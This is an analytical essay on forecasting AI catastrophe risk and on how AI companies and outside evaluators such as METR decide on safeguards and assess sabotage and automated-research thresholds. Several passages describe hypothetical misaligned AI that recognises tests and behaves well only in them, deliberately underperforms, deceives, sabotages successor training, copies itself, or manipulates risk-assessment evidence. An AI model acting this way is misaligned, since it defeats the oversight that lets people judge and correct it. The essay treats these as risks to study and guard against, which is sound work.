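These dates are about 20 years later than Kokotajlo's, partly because the definitions differ. Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates how fast AI will progress. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR estimated the equivalent task length for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Someone who expects AGI sooner because of this result should raise the chance of capability by any given year, but the result gives no reason to change the other two factors.

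### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued in 2024 that governments should ignore such probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. In their view, neither is available for human extinction by AI, so forecasters have only their own judgment, which they called "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were far apart even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave one close to zero.

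A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold, yet under a standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They also suspected that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, which would push the published figures up.

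Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that the danger was zero. They wanted governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk was negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they thought likely to *increase* existential risk. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, it is hard to see how anyone knows that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this objection by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle for deciding what to do when the risk is unknown, but it does not show how likely a catastrophe is. Doing nothing is also a decision, and anyone who defends a government for making it is relying on some rough view of the odds.

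Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University accepted much of this criticism but wanted different numbers. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one of which has a star on it. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence that the next roll will show a star is worth 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. Two sides are certainly blank, so as many as four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. A person who had to name a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

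For AI, Lohn would have each expert divide 100 percent among the evidence for catastrophe, the evidence against it and plain ignorance. He then calculates the probability from the evidence alone, by dividing the evidence for by the sum of the evidence for and against. He shows that the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 study might even agree on the case for catastrophe:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
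|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

Nobody asked the two groups for these figures, so they may have arrived at their answers in some other way. From what Lohn knows about them, they also seem to have differed over the evidence. The concerned group was impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

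Lohn's plausibility is a numerical judgment of possibility. It shares the usual weakness of such judgments, which is that almost anything is highly plausible to someone who knows almost nothing about it. The concerned group's 99.85 percent comes almost entirely from ignorance, and an alien invasion might score just as high. Lohn expects some of these figures to be alarmingly large. The 25 percent in the table is also fragile because it depends on the ratio between two tiny amounts of evidence.

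His method is more useful for showing why it matters what experts mean by the probability they don't assign to a catastrophe. Suppose two independent experts assign 15 and 20 percent to one. If they don't know about the rest, their combined evidence for a catastrophe comes to 32 percent. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule for combining their estimates gives 4.2 percent. Most surveys don't ask experts which they mean, though the same two estimates can support an alarming conclusion or a fairly calm one depending on the answer.

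### How far the comparison with missiles holds

Lohn uses Rumsfeld's phrase about known and unknown unknowns, and Narayanan and Kapoor use part of it. None of them discusses the missile forecasts or makes the comparison drawn here.

People estimating the danger from missiles or AI may not see the work that matters. North Korea could hide work in tunnels, and AI companies have unreleased models. The AI might also hide things from the company. In AI 2027, the misaligned system can recognise tests because they are shorter and simpler than its real work, and it behaves well in them. Passing such a test is therefore only weak evidence of safety, though it is not evidence of danger either. Researchers at OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, show that their methods would fail to catch a scheming AI. AI 2027 notes that this does not establish that they have one.

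There could also be little warning. The AI Futures Project imagines AI going from the level of a research engineer to surpassing all humans at everything in about a year, but thinks it might happen five times faster or slower, which gives a range of roughly ten weeks to five years. A government that could respond within a year would be in time across most of that range, but could be too late if the change took less than a year.

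Analysts of AI also have to separate capability from intention. When OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model could escape and copy itself to other computers, "AI 2027" notes that this shows only what the model can do, "not whether it would 'want' to do this". The past may also be a poor guide. The Commission called American and Soviet experience irrelevant to North Korea, and people who expect a sudden leap in AI say much the same about the history of electricity. The Commission's view proved more accurate for North Korea than for Iran, so a claim that the old pattern no longer applies can be right in one case and wrong in another.

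The comparison fails in several ways. Nobody in 1998 doubted that a country could build an ICBM, because several had done so. There has been no AI takeover, so people still argue over whether one is possible. The missile dispute therefore has no counterpart to a study like RAND's. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers counting the deaths AI has caused so far and extrapolating. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones people fear.

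AI developers have a great advantage over missile analysts because they can test the system itself. They can copy a model, put it through thousands of situations and examine its internal workings, whereas American analysts could not have North Korea repeat a launch when the first result was unclear. The tests have limits even when the AI isn't hiding anything, and no one can test a model that does not exist yet. Lohn cites a study in which models kept up a deception 85 percent of the time, and points out that experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive or how society would respond.

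In an AI takeover scenario, the adversary would also be the system itself rather than its developer. North Korea's government knew whether it had decided to build an ICBM and kept the answer secret. An AI company has no wish to lose control of its own product, though it may have commercial reasons to play down the danger. AI companies also tend to announce what they have decided to build. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", so there is no hidden starting date of the kind that made the Commission's five-year estimate impossible to check. The finished system's goals would be hidden, perhaps even from the company. Threats and sanctions, the usual ways to influence a foreign government's intentions, would not obviously work on goals that training had produced by accident. Better training might, an option the United States did not have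 with North Korea's government.

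## Safety decisions at AI companies: showing danger or ruling it out

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before anyone knows how dangerous it is. A company can wait to take precautions until someone has shown that the model is dangerous, or it can follow a *rule-out standard*, which requires precautions unless someone can show that the model is not dangerous. The choice matters only when the danger is "possible" in Sherman Kent's sense, neither certain nor ruled out.

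### Two precautions in 2025

Anthropic adopted a rule-out standard in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, the company stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. It began to require "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough from certain dangerous capabilities. If staff could not make that case, the model needed stronger safeguards.

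In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was able to help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it had not established that the model could do this either. It released the model under a stricter safety standard without being sure this was necessary, and said it might relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model fell short of the capability threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the safeguards would make the model harder to misuse and its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal.

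OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. In its system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's tests and risks, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards meant for a system that could.

Both companies acted on a possibility without reporting it as a finding. Anyone who read their announcements could tell how much was caution, whereas some analysts of Iraq had been cautious without telling their readers.

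The precaution also presumably had little effect on most customers, because Anthropic's new restrictions on use covered only work on such weapons, and mainly long requests for help from start to finish. But it has lasted, and in its July 2026 policy Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the safeguards. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that this later model had probably crossed the threshold. The safeguards did not always work. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months.

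### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company now puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to assess the danger from its models as a group.

The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The requirement to rule out danger now appears mainly in the industry recommendations, which call on developers to make "a strong argument" that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to this on its own, because if it paused and others did not, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

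Anthropic promises to delay its own work if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is about to develop such a model. To have that evidence, Anthropic would need to rule out hidden progress at rival companies. Companies keep their unreleased models secret, so this condition may seldom be met. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match.

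GovAI, a research group on AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to retain promises it would not follow in practice. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it pointed out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

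### The thresholds for sabotage and automated research

An AI system crosses the sabotage threshold when people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it is "plausible" that it "could" carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now this mainly means systems used inside AI companies, which might interfere with the training of their successors. The threshold depends on what a system could do, but the developer should then argue that its systems "will not" carry out such sabotage, which is a claim about what will happen.

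Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically. For the second test, Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would have had without much help from AI. The second test also requires that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and that progress is likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9-fold. At twice the pace, the gain in a year is 9², or 81-fold.

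This definition mixes things that Anthropic observes, expects, finds plausible and finds likely, and the company admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but says they might already have crossed the threshold.

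METR published its own estimate alongside that review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could tell from the index alone whether the true figure was above or below 2. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

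On 9 November, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company said in a filing for investors that it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. The 1999 missile estimate had similarly brought its dates forward by counting a first flight test as the start of the threat.

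Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged the current evidence sufficient to conclude that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress requires software to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power supplies part of that progress. If software depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, the labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This warning is conditional, like the Commission's five-year figure, and includes no estimate of how likely the acceleration is to compound.

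Crossing the threshold has fewer consequences than one might expect from the argument over it, and does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, invest in security, and have an outside reviewer examine any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that has crossed the threshold.

### Unable to, or unlikely to

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model was "not close to substituting for" the company's researchers. This is a claim about ability, so if it is true, it holds whatever goals the model has. In its sabotage reports, Anthropic instead rated the level of risk. It concluded in the pilot report, which covered its models of summer 2025, that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and it reached almost the same conclusion in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. By August 2026 the rating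 had risen from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the August judgment into parts. Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and that nobody has found is "very unlikely". If it exists, people are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose these phrases stand for a 20 percent chance of the capabilities, a 5 percent chance of the misalignment and a 40 percent chance that prevention fails. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then:

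0.2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.004

If a more capable model raises the first figure to 80 percent, the chance becomes 1.6 percent, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned. The increase could be larger, because a model that is better at acting covertly would probably raise the other two figures too. Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

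An argument that the model is incapable of causing the harm avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on the model's goals. But it becomes weaker with every improvement in the model. Anthropic expects this in its policy, which allows a simple case based on a model's limitations while sabotage is "merely plausible". As the danger becomes harder to rule out, developers will need monitoring, limits on the systems' access, and evidence that the systems are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic also warns in the policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and manipulate the evidence. The August report already includes Claude's review of the report's sabotage assessment.

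### Tests of ability and a trial of actual help

Biological weapons are a contrasting case because researchers can measure how much a model helps a person. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Its higher threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

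Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence for the November judgment. Of 32 people who worked on two test scenarios with the model, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team had yet produced a report that scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but complained that nobody could tell what score would have crossed the threshold, and he doubted that the method would detect a sudden improvement in advance.

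Exercises like these test how good a plan a model can help produce, as judged by experts. A trial of actual help gives the model to some people and not to others, then compares what they achieve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. A model can give correct instructions to someone who still lacks the skill to carry them out.

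The models may still have helped, despite this result. If 10 percent of novices would complete the tasks unaided and AI doubled that to 20 percent, a trial of 153 novices, half of them with AI, would find a significant difference only about four times in ten. The result is also weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, which is more than a year newer than the models tested, and about the higher threshold, which concerns expert teams.

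The trial is more relevant to Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, a model from the same period. If such models barely helped novices, the danger that Anthropic could not exclude in May 2025 was probably small. That evidence came nine months later, when the companies had already moved on to stronger models. A company that waited for such trials would mostly learn about its old products. Tests of ability can keep up better, but they have problems too. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1, pointed out that Anthropic's judgment depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

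### Who checks the judgment

The companies make these judgments about their own products. METR has reviewed Anthropic's since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it saw an unredacted draft. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a "very low" risk of automating research with catastrophic results. It accepted the conclusion but not Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and its summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests. The Gates panel had likewise accepted the 1995 missile forecast while criticising the analysis behind it.

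Access has improved since then. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access like an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ, and so do those of the 1998 Commission:

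| Reviewers | What they could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Secrets from across the intelligence agencies | Congress received the full report and the public a summary |
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can redact any non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so |
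| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope for each | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that under the older terms they had only the Risk Report to work from. For its study of acceleration, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

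The redactions were a bigger problem for readers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions, but it could not publish its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI, so the public has to take that judgment on trust. Most of the Commission's report was secret too, but members of Congress could read it and question the commissioners.

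The Commission's members were also nominated by congressional leaders of both parties, whereas AI companies agree to their own assessors. Anthropic's policy for formal reviews of its Risk Reports limits this freedom a little. It excludes organisations with a financial stake in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, must approve the reviewers. The trust can also demand a review, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

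An outside panel that saw the evidence from every company could make comparisons that an assessor inside one company cannot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was a step towards this. Such a panel would also need instructions to say how likely each danger is, since the Commission saw almost everything the agencies had and still gave no odds.

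### Costs without end and warnings that come too late

A rule-out standard can go on imposing costs indefinitely because tests may never satisfy it. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and uses a test that misses the capability 20 percent of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2.2 percent:

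(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

A standard that requires a chance below 1 percent would still demand precautions. Passing a second test would lower the chance to about 0.4 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. But a model that recognises tests and deliberately does badly would get past both, and no number of similar tests would be enough. Thielmann complained that analysts assumed Iraq had a capability if nobody could disprove it, and the same complaint would then apply to every advanced model.

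How much this matters depends on the precaution. Narrow filters on weapons questions may be worth keeping for years to guard against a small chance of catastrophe. A ban on training new models would sacrifice far more, including whatever good those models might have done, so it would need much stronger reasons. A rule can also include a way to end the precaution, as Anthropic's did in 2025, although this is of little use if newer models keep coming closer to the threshold.

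The argument against waiting for proof of danger is that it may come too late to act on. *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing by Ghosts in the Machine, reports that the company admitted in a filing that it had in the past failed to notice a dramatic acceleration until after it had occurred. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had also stopped distinguishing between its strongest models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found such abilities increasingly hard to measure. If progress has doubled in speed, a safeguard that takes a year to build must now handle as much improvement as used to take two years. Someone who waits for proof before starting work on it may no longer have enough warning to finish in time.

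Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial answer in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

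The 90-day wait ends whether or not anyone has proved the model safe. If progress were twice as fast as before, the wait would delay about six months' worth of progress at the old pace, which is a real but limited drawback. The power to block training is more open-ended. An official who had to prove danger first might never act in time, but the power to stop any training not proved safe would allow an official to stop nearly all of it. A workable law would have to define how likely a catastrophe must be before the government could step in, and who would estimate that likelihood.

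David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios report of December 2026. The suspicion is reasonable, since large labs can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic's policy says that such rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and whether a law did so would be a fair test of the charge. But Anthropic's motives do not show how likely the danger is, just as the Clinton administration's interest in a reassuring missile estimate did not show that the estimate was wrong. A law that bound every frontier lab would also remove the reason Anthropic now gives for not committing to the stricter standard unilaterally.
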